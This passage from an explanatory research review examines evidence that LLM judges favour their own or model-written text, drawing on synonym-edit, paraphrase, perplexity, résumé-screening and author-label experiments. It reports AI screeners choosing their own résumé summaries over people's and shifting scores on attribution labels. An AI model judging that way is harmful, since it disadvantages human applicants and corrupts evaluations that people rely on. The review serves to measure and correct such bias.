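| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are between 3 and 7 percentage points, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognition does not easily explain Mistral-Small's results. It identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases and gained the most from the synonyms. The recognition figures appear to cover more than the harmful cases, so the columns may not be exactly comparable. Even so, Mistral-Small's preference for its own answers did not come from recognition that it could report when asked.

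Changing words can also make an answer worse, which would make any judge less likely to prefer it. Mahbub and Feng checked for this in three ways. They had each judge compare answers by two other models, before and after the same edits, and every judge's preferences moved significantly less than when the edited answer was its own. They used OpenAI's o3 as a stand-in for human raters and found that the edits had little effect on its judgements. They also hired 30 annotators, who made 2,500 blind comparisons of 500 answers before and after editing and found no difference in quality.

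The first check is the study's best evidence that a model treats its own text differently, because the edited answers were the same and only the judge changed. It does not prove that the model recognises its own text, because a judge that simply favoured probable text would also react more to edits in its own answers. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because some detectors of machine-written text rely on a similar effect, in which changing a few words lowers the probability a model assigns to its own text much more than it would for someone else's.

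The edits can also turn a judge away from its own answer when that answer is right. Across all the questions where exactly one answer was right, six of the nine judges became more accurate and three became less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most (5.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most (2.8%), so the edits seem to have pushed DeepSeek-V3's votes away from its own answer whether or not that answer was right.

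A coding version of the test also used an outside model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to restyle the programs, and the researchers kept only rewrites whose output matched the original's on every test. On problems that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong and GPT-3.5 Turbo had got right, Llama-3.3's accuracy as a judge rose from 22.7% to 54.5%. Its recognition of its own code barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the gain. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy did not change against three of the six competitors. The samples are small, and some percentages are consistent with about 20 cases or fewer.

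### When the judge does the paraphrasing

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would read as if the judge had written them. The judge identified its own answer and chose its own wrong answer more often than before, even though the paraphrasing should have removed any stylistic cues it was relying on.

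They conclude that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, an effect they call shared belief. This would also explain why recognition rose, because when both answers are in the judge's own words, the best remaining clue to which one it wrote is which one it believes. Eliminating self-preference completely would then mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which they consider implausible.

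The judge may also have dropped evidence or weakened the reasoning when it paraphrased, because it was rewriting an argument for an option it had rejected. The human comparison covered the synonym edits, but Mahbub and Feng report no equivalent check for the paraphrases. An outside model could have read the competitor's answers before and after paraphrasing to test whether they had become less convincing.

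Another experiment tested whether style or belief had more influence on the judges. The researchers swapped the reasons, so that the judge's wrong option came with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option came with one written by the judge. The two weaker judges became less accurate, because they stuck with their original option now that the competitor had written the reason for it. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option when their own model had written the reason for it.

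This result comes closer to persuasion than any other in the study, because a model that had chosen one option in an earlier session endorsed another after reading an argument written by the same model. But stronger models probably also write better arguments, which might have persuaded any reader. To show a same-model advantage, the experiment would need a third model to read the same swapped pairs.

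In a persuasion experiment, the experimenter can remove part of the shared-belief problem by assigning each persuader a side. The same-model persuader can then argue for a conclusion that the target rejects, even though the two share many premises.

### The same task with a control

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to QuALITY for three of the five judges by subtracting each judge's vote for other models' wrong answers to the same question. The columns are the same as in the earlier table, plus the range of the excess across competitors.

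| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer | Control vote | Excess | Range across competitors | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 pp | −15.2 to −2.5 pp | 2,259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 pp | −12.9 to −4.2 pp | 2,341 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 pp | 5.8 to 8.0 pp | 2,146 |

The two small judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng's view that harmful self-preference belongs to the larger models. It also means that the small judges were making ordinary mistakes about a hard passage when they chose their own wrong answers. Any improvement in these judges from the synonyms must have had another cause, perhaps that the synonyms made a wrong answer read less naturally to that judge.

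Llama 4 Scout does have a real excess of 6.5 points that remains after the control. It is positive against all four competitors and rests on over 2,000 cases, but it is less than a fifth of the original 35.3%. The re-test leaves out Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, although DeepSeek-V3 was the original study's clearest case of harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues also give no separate figures for reworded answers, so nobody has shown that synonyms reduce the remaining 6.5 points.

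### Favouring predictable text

A judge could favour its own text without recognizing it or agreeing with it, simply because the text is easy for it to predict. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text *x* of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) written in reply to a prompt *q*:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

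where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. If it gives every token a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, but so does any other text that resembles it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed this as the cause of self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' responses, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

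They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses and compared how often the model and the human voters chose the first. Most of the models tended to choose the more predictable response, and four of the six they could test did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, it made little difference whether one of the responses was the judge's own. On this account, self-preference is a by-product of preferring familiar text.

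The analysis is correlational because Wataoka and colleagues did not change a text's perplexity and measure the effect on the verdict. It also leaves out GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexity values. They added newer Llama models, but Chatbot Arena had no responses from these models, so they could not compare how each one judged its own text and others' text.

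Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing is a rough test of whether judges favour their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them. Having the judge rewrite a competitor's answer should make that answer more predictable to the judge and so weaken its preference for its own, but the preference grew. This does not refute the explanation, because Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, which depends on content as well as wording. An argument for option C will have high perplexity for a judge that predicts option B, whatever its style.

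Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the predictability explanation more directly. Their judges decided whether an output met a list of yes-or-no criteria. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They then calculated this ratio for the quarter of outputs that each of nine open models found most predictable. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio there should be close to 1. It was 0.94 for following instructions and 1.03 for medical conversations, but 1.48 for code, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. Something besides predictability seems to contribute to self-preference in code, unless the judges' own programs were still the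 more predictable ones within that quarter. The estimates for the less predictable quarters were too uncertain to use.

Pombal and colleagues also split the outputs by whether the judge said it had written them. For code, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge claimed its own output and 0.72 when it did not. This fits the recognition account, but a judge that thinks a program is correct may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it.

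Two other studies found preferences that predictability does not fully explain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour English answers over translated ones only because English is more predictable to them. The preferences of one multilingual judge, M-Prometheus-14B, correlated with differences in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, and it leaned towards English over Chinese even at the same perplexity difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, scores for identical texts changed with the author's label, which predictability cannot explain.

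### One outside paraphraser for every text

In all their main tests, Mahbub and Feng edited only one of the two answers. They either replaced words with synonyms in the judge's own answer or paraphrased the competitor's. They list editing both answers as future work. When only one text is rewritten, the experimenter cannot tell the effect of rewriting from the effect of authorship.

A paraphraser also leaves its own style behind. If the target does the paraphrasing, every text starts to sound like the target, and if another persuader does it, that persuader gains any advantage its style carries. The paraphraser should therefore come from a different model family than any persuader or target. Complete independence is hard to guarantee because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most models are probably related to some degree through similar training data or training on one another's outputs.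 *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that a judge's post-training data influences its self-preference, so a paraphraser trained on the target's outputs would be a poor choice.

For a persuasion experiment, the control would work as follows:

1. Collect arguments for the same claim from the target's own model, another model and a human.
2. Give all of them to one uninvolved paraphraser, with the same instructions and length limit and no information about who wrote them.
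3. Check that each paraphrase keeps every claim and piece of evidence. If one fails, drop all the arguments for that question, so that the authors stay matched.
4. Show the target the originals in some sessions and the paraphrases in others, one argument at a time, and measure its belief shift.
5. Show both versions to a third model that wrote none of them, to measure how much persuasive force the paraphrasing removed.

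Step 5 matters because weaker arguments leave less room for a difference between authors. In the earlier invented example, the target moved 18 pp after its own model's argument and 12 pp after another model's. If paraphrasing weakened every argument by a third, the shifts would fall to 12 and 8 pp, and the same-model advantage would fall from 6 to 4 pp, even if style had never affected the target. The experimenter can attribute a drop in the advantage to wording only if the drop is larger than the weakening alone would cause.

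Paraphrasing does not remove content that both copies of the model share, such as a belief about how much notice a tenant must give. If same-model arguments are still more persuasive after paraphrasing, the cause may be shared premises or errors, or a difference in quality that the matching missed.

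## Letting the evaluating model rewrite a human's résumé

In style transfer, a model rewrites someone else's content in its own words, and the experimenter tests whether a copy of that model prefers the new version. Hiring is a natural setting for this test because applicants use LLMs to polish their résumés and employers use LLMs to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had nine models choose between versions of the same candidate's résumé. The larger models strongly preferred their own wording to a person's, with a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Most of that preference disappeared when the competing text came from another model.

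The study measured which texts the models preferred. No model gave an opinion of a candidate before reading the versions, so the study could not measure a change in belief.

### What the models wrote

Xu and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés that job seekers had put on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before LLMs came into wide use. They kept the 2,245 that had a usable executive summary, the free-text paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. They replaced only that paragraph, because a model rewriting the work history or education might get facts wrong.

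In the main experiment, each model read a résumé with the summary removed and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, which is closer to composing than to rewriting. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the person's own summary, with instructions to make it clearer and more polished without adding or removing any claim.

The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-7B, and LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Acting as a résumé screener, each model then read two versions of one candidate's résumé and answered "A" or "B" for the stronger. All nine compared their own version with the person's. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B also compared their versions with one another's. The order within each pair was random, but each judge saw each pair only once.

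### What a self-preference of 82% means

The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks its own}) - P(\text{judge picks the person's})$$

The judge has to pick one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A judge with no preference would pick each version half the time and have a bias of 0. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Xu and colleagues sometimes say that a model with such a bias is that much "more likely" to choose its own text, which understates the preference, since 91% is about ten times 9%.

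Simply counting choices gave a bias between 26% and 98% for eight of the nine models. The range of 67% to 82% comes from a conditional logistic regression meant to remove differences in quality. The regression compares the two summaries in each pair and estimates β, the increase in a summary's log-odds of being chosen if the judge wrote it, holding the measured features of the text equal. With those features equal, the judge picks its own summary with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so the probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

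The table applies this formula to the published coefficients for both experiments.

| Judge | Bias, new summary | Own chosen | Bias, polished summary | Own chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 49% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 89% | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 89% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 84% | 54% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 83% | 63% | 82% |
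| Mistral-7B | 28% | 64% | 26% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12% | 56% | 3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −1% | 49% | −6% | 47% |

The headline range differs between versions of the study. The first version gave 68% to 88%, and a conference abstract by Xu and colleagues gave 68% to 92%. GPT-4o's figure fell from 88% to 82% even though the regression still used 2,245 pairs, so the result probably depends on details of the analysis.

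### Did the rewriting leave quality unchanged?

In the main experiment, the two versions often differed in content, although Xu and colleagues describe them as conveying the same content. In their appendix, one person's summary says that the candidate wants a customer service job and is good at resolving network issues. GPT-4o's summary of the same candidate leaves out the network issues and lists fluency in Twi, a degree from Ohio State University, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judges were told to choose based on relevance, skills and experience, so a judge may have been right to pick GPT-4o's version.

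The word limit did not equalise length within pairs either. GPT-4o-mini's summaries average 66 words and the human ones 71, but GPT-4o-mini's range from 49 to 79 words while the human ones range from 3 to 1,216. A quarter of the people wrote 32 words or fewer.

The regression is supposed to correct for such differences. Its controls count kinds of words, punctuation and markers of tone, and score how closely a summary overlaps with the rest of the résumé, but none of them measures whether the summary makes a good case for the candidate. Some of them also describe style. A model could favour its own text because of its style, so holding these controls equal could hide part of a real authorship effect. The regression also has little variation to estimate effects from when a judge nearly always makes the same choice. A raw bias of 98% means that the judge picked the person's summary in about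 22 of the 2,245 pairs.

Human readers offer a better check on quality. Xu and colleagues hired 18 annotators, who compared 30 pairs for each matchup without knowing who had written what. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B each chose its own summary even where the annotators had preferred the one written by a person. This suggests that quality as people judge it doesn't fully explain the models' preference. However, 30 pairs is a small sample, and the annotators chose the summary that better represented the original résumé, while the models chose the stronger candidate.

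In the polishing experiment, which comes closest to holding the facts fixed, the six largest biases fell from 67–82% to 47–69%, with GPT-4o's dropping the most. Some of the original preference therefore seems to have come from the content of the new summaries, though a polished text also keeps more of the person's phrasing and so has less of the model's style. A bias of 47% is still large, but much of it could reflect better writing. Almost any edit would improve this sentence from a bank teller's summary in the appendix: "My goal is to gain more hands on experience within the chosen work".

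The models sometimes added information despite being told to add nothing. LLaMA-3.2-1B's version of one customer service summary claims experience in "driving business growth", which the original does not mention. To guard against this, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, run an automatic check before scoring that discards any version whose evidence of competence has changed. Across six open-model set-ups, screening decisions were still unstable when only the presentation differed. Wording can therefore change a screener's decision even when the facts stay the same, and the screener need not have written the text.

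### Shortlists and remedies

To estimate how the preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each of 30 runs per occupation, they drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the person's own summary and once with a summary written by the judge model. The judge, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.3-70B, then picked four of the ten entries. A judge with no preference would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over the three judges, candidates whose summary came from the judge model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work.

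If the 60% is a ratio of chances, the judge's summaries took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a difference in the share of places, they took 3.2. On either reading, the simulation does not test whether the employer's model helps an applicant more than another company's model would, because every applicant used the employer's model or none.

Two remedies reduced the judge's preference for its own summaries over human ones. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The second was a majority vote among the judge, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B.

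| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues chose these remedies to disrupt self-recognition. But the instruction mentions only human and AI writing, not the judge's own text, so its effect is equally consistent with a general preference for AI writing.

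Majority voting would have reduced the bias even if recognition played no part. The two small models were close to indifferent in the main experiment, and two voters choosing at random would halve any bias. Half the time they would agree and decide the result, and the other half they would split and leave the decision to the judge. This would reduce GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%, compared with the 30% that the panel reached. Random votes would also halve the judge's ability to pick the better candidate, which is a serious drawback of reducing bias this way.

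### Against another model's summary

A judge's own summary differs from a person's because it was written by a model, and because that model is the judge. Comparing it with another model's summary removes the first difference, so that comparison is the relevant one for same-model authorship.

The judges' bias towards their own summaries varied widely in the raw choices. DeepSeek-V3's bias was 69% against LLaMA-3.3-70B's summaries and 28% against GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's was 45% against LLaMA's but −39% against DeepSeek's, so it picked DeepSeek's summary about 70% of the time. LLaMA's was 1.6% against GPT-4o's and −6.7% against DeepSeek's. With the regression controls, every bias was between −18% and 16%. When the annotators' verdicts were the standard of quality, none of the three judges showed a statistically significant bias. LLaMA's estimated bias towards its own summaries over GPT-4o's was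 13%, with a confidence interval from −22% to 47%.

Even these figures mix self-preference with quality, since a judge may pick its own summary because it is better. But the two judges in each matchup read the same pairs, so their choices can be compared. For one model's summaries in each matchup, the table shows how often that model and its rival chose them, calculated from the published coefficients.

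| Matchup | Task | Share choosing the first model's summary: the first model | The second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | New | 56% | 59% | −3 pp |
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | Polished | 62% | 61% | 1 pp |
| DeepSeek-V3 against LLaMA-3.3-70B | New | 58% | 49% | 9 pp |
| DeepSeek-V3 against LLaMA-3.3-70B | Polished | 54% | 47% | 7 pp |
| GPT-4o against LLaMA-3.3-70B | New | 52% | 52% | under 1 pp |
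| GPT-4o against LLaMA-3.3-70B | Polished | 37% | 33% | 4 pp |

The last row shows why a judge's bias can mislead when taken alone. Xu and colleagues report substantial self-preference in LLaMA, with a bias of 33%, when it compares its polished summaries with GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o also chose LLaMA's versions 63% of the time, compared with 67% for LLaMA itself, so only the 4-point difference could come from LLaMA having written them. Similarly, an applicant screened by GPT-4o would have done better to use DeepSeek-V3 than GPT-4o.

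Only DeepSeek and LLaMA show a clear gap in both experiments, at 7 to 9 points. Without the controls, the gaps involving LLaMA are much larger, at 31 points against DeepSeek and 23 against GPT-4o. However, LLaMA split its raw choices almost evenly in the main experiment, and a judge that cannot tell two summaries apart will show a gap with any judge that can, even if neither favors its own writing. A third model judging the same pairs would help separate this explanation from self-preference, but each judge in the study compared only pairs that included its own summary.

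### A preference that models share

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, includes the missing comparison, in which one model judges another model's text against a person's. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each of which already had a description written by a person. The same five models then chose between a human and a model description of the same item, with each pair shown in both orders.

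The judges had to recommend a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to purchase, and were not asked which text was better. This task is closer to persuasion than scoring prose is, because the judge decides about the item based on its description. But the judge makes only one choice, with no earlier opinion to compare it with.

To check quality, thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each description. They could also state no preference. Laurito and colleagues treat the assistants' preferences as an upper limit on how much better the model's descriptions were.

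| Item | Writer | People chose the model's item | Models chose the model's item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The bias is clearest for products, where people mostly preferred the human descriptions and the models did not. For papers, people also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may have preferred them partly because they were better. Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary, and six people per kind of item are too few for firm conclusions.

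The subtitle of their 2024 preprint, *AI-AI Bias*, says that LLMs favour "Their Own Generated Content", meaning text by LLMs as a class. This differs from a model favouring text it wrote itself, since other models favoured GPT-4's text at least as often as GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 had written the product description, GPT-4 chose the product 88% of the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B each 89%, and Mixtral 95%. Under the measure that Xu and colleagues use, GPT-4's 88% becomes a self-preference of 76%, well inside their range of 67% to 82%. Mixtral did not write the text, but its 95% becomes 90% on the same measure.

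A judge that favours model-written text in general would therefore strongly prefer its own text to a human's, even if same-model authorship had no effect. To detect such an effect, the experimenter has to test whether the judge favours its own text more than other models favour that text, after adjusting for how much the judge favours model-written text in general.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this with the published data of Laurito and colleagues. For writer *i* and judge *j*, the share of choices that went to the model's text is

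$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall level, *a* is how attractive a writer's text is to every judge, *b* is how strongly a judge leans towards model text, and *e* is noise. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra share that a model's text gets from its own model.

Pooled across the three kinds of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. It was 1.3 points for products and −1.0 for papers. To test whether the pooled figure could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "the same model" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a value at least as large. The judge that chose a writer's text most often was the writer's own model in only 4 of the 15 combinations of writer and item type.

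The estimate was largest for films, at 5.4 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 12.1. This was also the task in which the models had only a title and a year to write from, so they relied on information about the film from their training. A copy of the model would have the same information, which may have contributed to the larger estimate. But the film data are noisy, and GPT-3.5 gave no usable choice in more than a fifth of its film trials.

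The data could have detected a pooled advantage of 5 points with 97% probability, but they provide little evidence about one of 3 points or less. The five models are also old, with the newest dating from 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that whether models share the same taste matters to its business. His calculations use the original study's public counts.

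Żatuchin found a different result in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. Four models each answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Their bias towards the generated passage was 14.8 points higher when they had written it themselves, the strongest result possible in a test on four models. A passage from another model in the same family had nearly as large an effect. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes to answer a question restates what the model already believes, so this may be the shared-belief effect that Mahbub and Feng described. In the product and résumé experiments, the judge worked from facts the experimenter had supplied about an item or candidate it had no opinion on. A persuasion experiment on factual questions would be more like Tan and colleagues' experiment.

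## Swapping the label that says who wrote the text

In the résumé and product experiments, the judges saw no author's name. Agents that exchange messages often see one, because the software that connects them can label each message with its sender. An attribution swap isolates the effect of that label by changing it while keeping the text the same. The experiments below measured scores, votes and decisions about edits, not belief shift.

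### Real names carry a reputation

The obvious way to label a text is with the name of a model. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three models then voted for the best post under each title. They saw the 30 posts with no label, with the true author's name, and with two different sets of false names. The table shows how often each model voted for its own posts.

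| Judge | No label | Its own name | A rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% (as ChatGPT), 18% (as Gemini) |

The "Claude" label raised scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them, whichever model was judging. Gemini voted for its own posts 11% of the time when they carried its own name and 51% when the same posts carried Claude's. These figures do not fit Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own.

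When Claude saw the true names, its votes for its own posts rose by 13 points, but ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts also rose, by 11 points. That leaves about 2 points that could come from self-preference, which is too little to mean anything with ten titles. A real name lets the judge identify whether the text is its own, but it also triggers whatever the judge has learned about that company's products. When the judge's own model has a good or bad reputation, nobody can separate these two effects.

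### Judging a choice of story ideas

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Songeun Chae and colleagues removed the names and the prose. They started with 200 story constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models each made 30 selections, for a total of 300, picking the 20 constraints they considered most useful for writing a single story. No model wrote the story. Every selection draws on the same 200 sentences, so its wording cannot reveal which model made it.

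The models still differed recognisably in what they selected. A simple classifier compared each selection with the five most similar ones of known origin and named the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 and all 30 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only four by Grok 4.3 and three by Mistral Large 3. A judge has a harder task than the classifier because it sees one selection at a time and has no labelled examples for comparison.

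In the blind test, all ten models scored all 300 unlabeled selections three times on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 (+1.09 points) and GPT-5.5 (+0.86) favored their own most, while Grok 4.3 (−0.67) and the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (−0.90) scored their own lowest relative to others'.

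These gaps may only show that some models pick better constraints than others. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections some of its highest scores, so Kimi had good reason to do the same. To correct for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats each score as a sum of parts:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

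Here β₀ is the overall average, and "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The term *u* is how high the judge's scores tend to be, *v* is how well the selecting model's choices do with all judges, *w* is how good the particular selection is, and ε is the noise in a single evaluation. The regression treats *u*, *v* and *w* as random deviations around zero, so it pulls estimates based on little data towards zero. The coefficient β_S is the extra score that a judge gives its own selections, beyond what its usual scoring and their general quality would predict.

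Suppose the overall average is 4.5, a judge usually scores 0.3 below that average, and judges in general score this model's selections 0.8 above it. The regression predicts that the judge will give its own selections 4.5 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 5.0. If it actually gives them 5.1, its self-preference is 0.1, although it scores them 0.9 above its usual score. Żatuchin's calculation on product descriptions follows the same logic.

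With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between the selections, and in every category they put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Without those two judges, β_S fell to +0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06).

A judge that gives every selection the same score can appear to prefer its own selections in this regression. If it gives everything 5.5 while the other judges mark its selections down by 0.8, the regression counts the 0.8 difference as self-preference, because it uses the other judges' scores as the baseline. The random judge described earlier has the same problem and looks biased whenever its own answers are weak.

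The result depends on whether two judges are dropped, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the self effect vary by judge. The average effect stayed at +0.181, but its interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44, which includes zero. The effects for individual judges had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The data therefore give no good evidence that all ten models share a self-preference, but some models may have one and others may have the opposite.

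The blind test is also limited as evidence about arguments because a list of ready-made sentences contains no reasoning, and Roytburg and colleagues' largest judges still favoured the reasoning in their own answers. The models also chose constraints for their usefulness in one story, while the judges scored originality as well. Kimi rated its own selections 2.28 points more coherent than other models' but 1.04 points less original, as one would expect if it had looked for ideas that fit together.

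### The label against the actual source

For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally in the blind test. Within a pair, the average scores differed by at most 0.25 points and the scores on each quality by at most one point. This gave 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored each selection alone, once with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model". Neither label named a company, so a company's reputation could not affect the scores.

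Half of the labels were false. The design crosses two factors with two levels each, the actual source and the attributed source, and every combination occurs equally often. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The columns differ much more than the rows. Chae and colleagues estimated the size of each effect with a second regression, which again allowed for each judge's generosity and each selection's quality:

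$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{actual}) + u_{\text{judge}} + w_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

"Label" is 1 when the prompt calls the selection the judge's own, and "actual" is 1 when it really is. The coefficients can be read almost directly from the table:

- The label effect β_L is the gain from the "own" label on another model's selection: 4.91 − 4.48 = +0.43.
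- The source effect β_A is the gain from actual authorship when the label says "another language model": 4.50 − 4.48 = +0.02.
- The interaction β_LA is the difference between the label's effect on the judge's own selections and its effect on other models': (4.92 − 4.50) − (4.91 − 4.48) = −0.01.

Only the label effect was statistically significant. It was positive for all four qualities, ranging from +0.29 for coherence to +0.57 for dimensionality, where it was about a third of the scores' standard deviation. The near-zero interaction means a false label had about as much effect as a true one. If the judges had recognised their own selections, false labels should have had less influence.

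The +0.02 doesn't show that actual authorship makes no difference, because Chae and colleagues chose the pairs so that it would be close to zero. Suppose a judge overrates its own selections by half a point. If it scores one of them at 5.0, that selection deserves only 4.5, but the matching procedure pairs it with another model's selection that scores 5.0 and deserves it. The judge also rates the two equally in the labelled test, so the source effect is zero and the bias goes undetected. Chae and colleagues therefore treat β_A as a check that the matching worked. The evidence on actual authorship comes from the blind test, not from the labelled test, which is evidence about labels.

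### Raising its own or lowering the other's

A score gap of 0.43 between the labels could mean that "your own selection" raises scores, that "another language model" lowers them, or both. Chae and colleagues compared each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores for the same selections. An asterisk marks a change significantly different from zero.

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label | Gap | Pattern |
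|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13* | −0.52* | 0.65 | symmetric |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30* | −0.34* | 0.64 | symmetric |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18* | −0.44* | 0.62 | symmetric |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15* | −0.39* | 0.53 | symmetric |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08* | −0.27* | 0.35 | symmetric |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13* | −0.20* | 0.32 | symmetric |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44* | +0.10 | 0.34 | self-boost |
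| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28* | −0.02 | 0.30 | self-boost |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34* | 0.32 | other-penalty |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19* | −0.38* | 0.19 | general penalty |

All ten judges scored a selection higher when the label called it their own. Six judges showed a "symmetric" pattern, which means only that the two labels moved scores in opposite directions. In all six, the penalty for "another language model" was larger than the bonus for "your own selection". GPT-5.5 gave no bonus. For most of these models, the label effect comes mainly from lower scores for work labeled as another model's.

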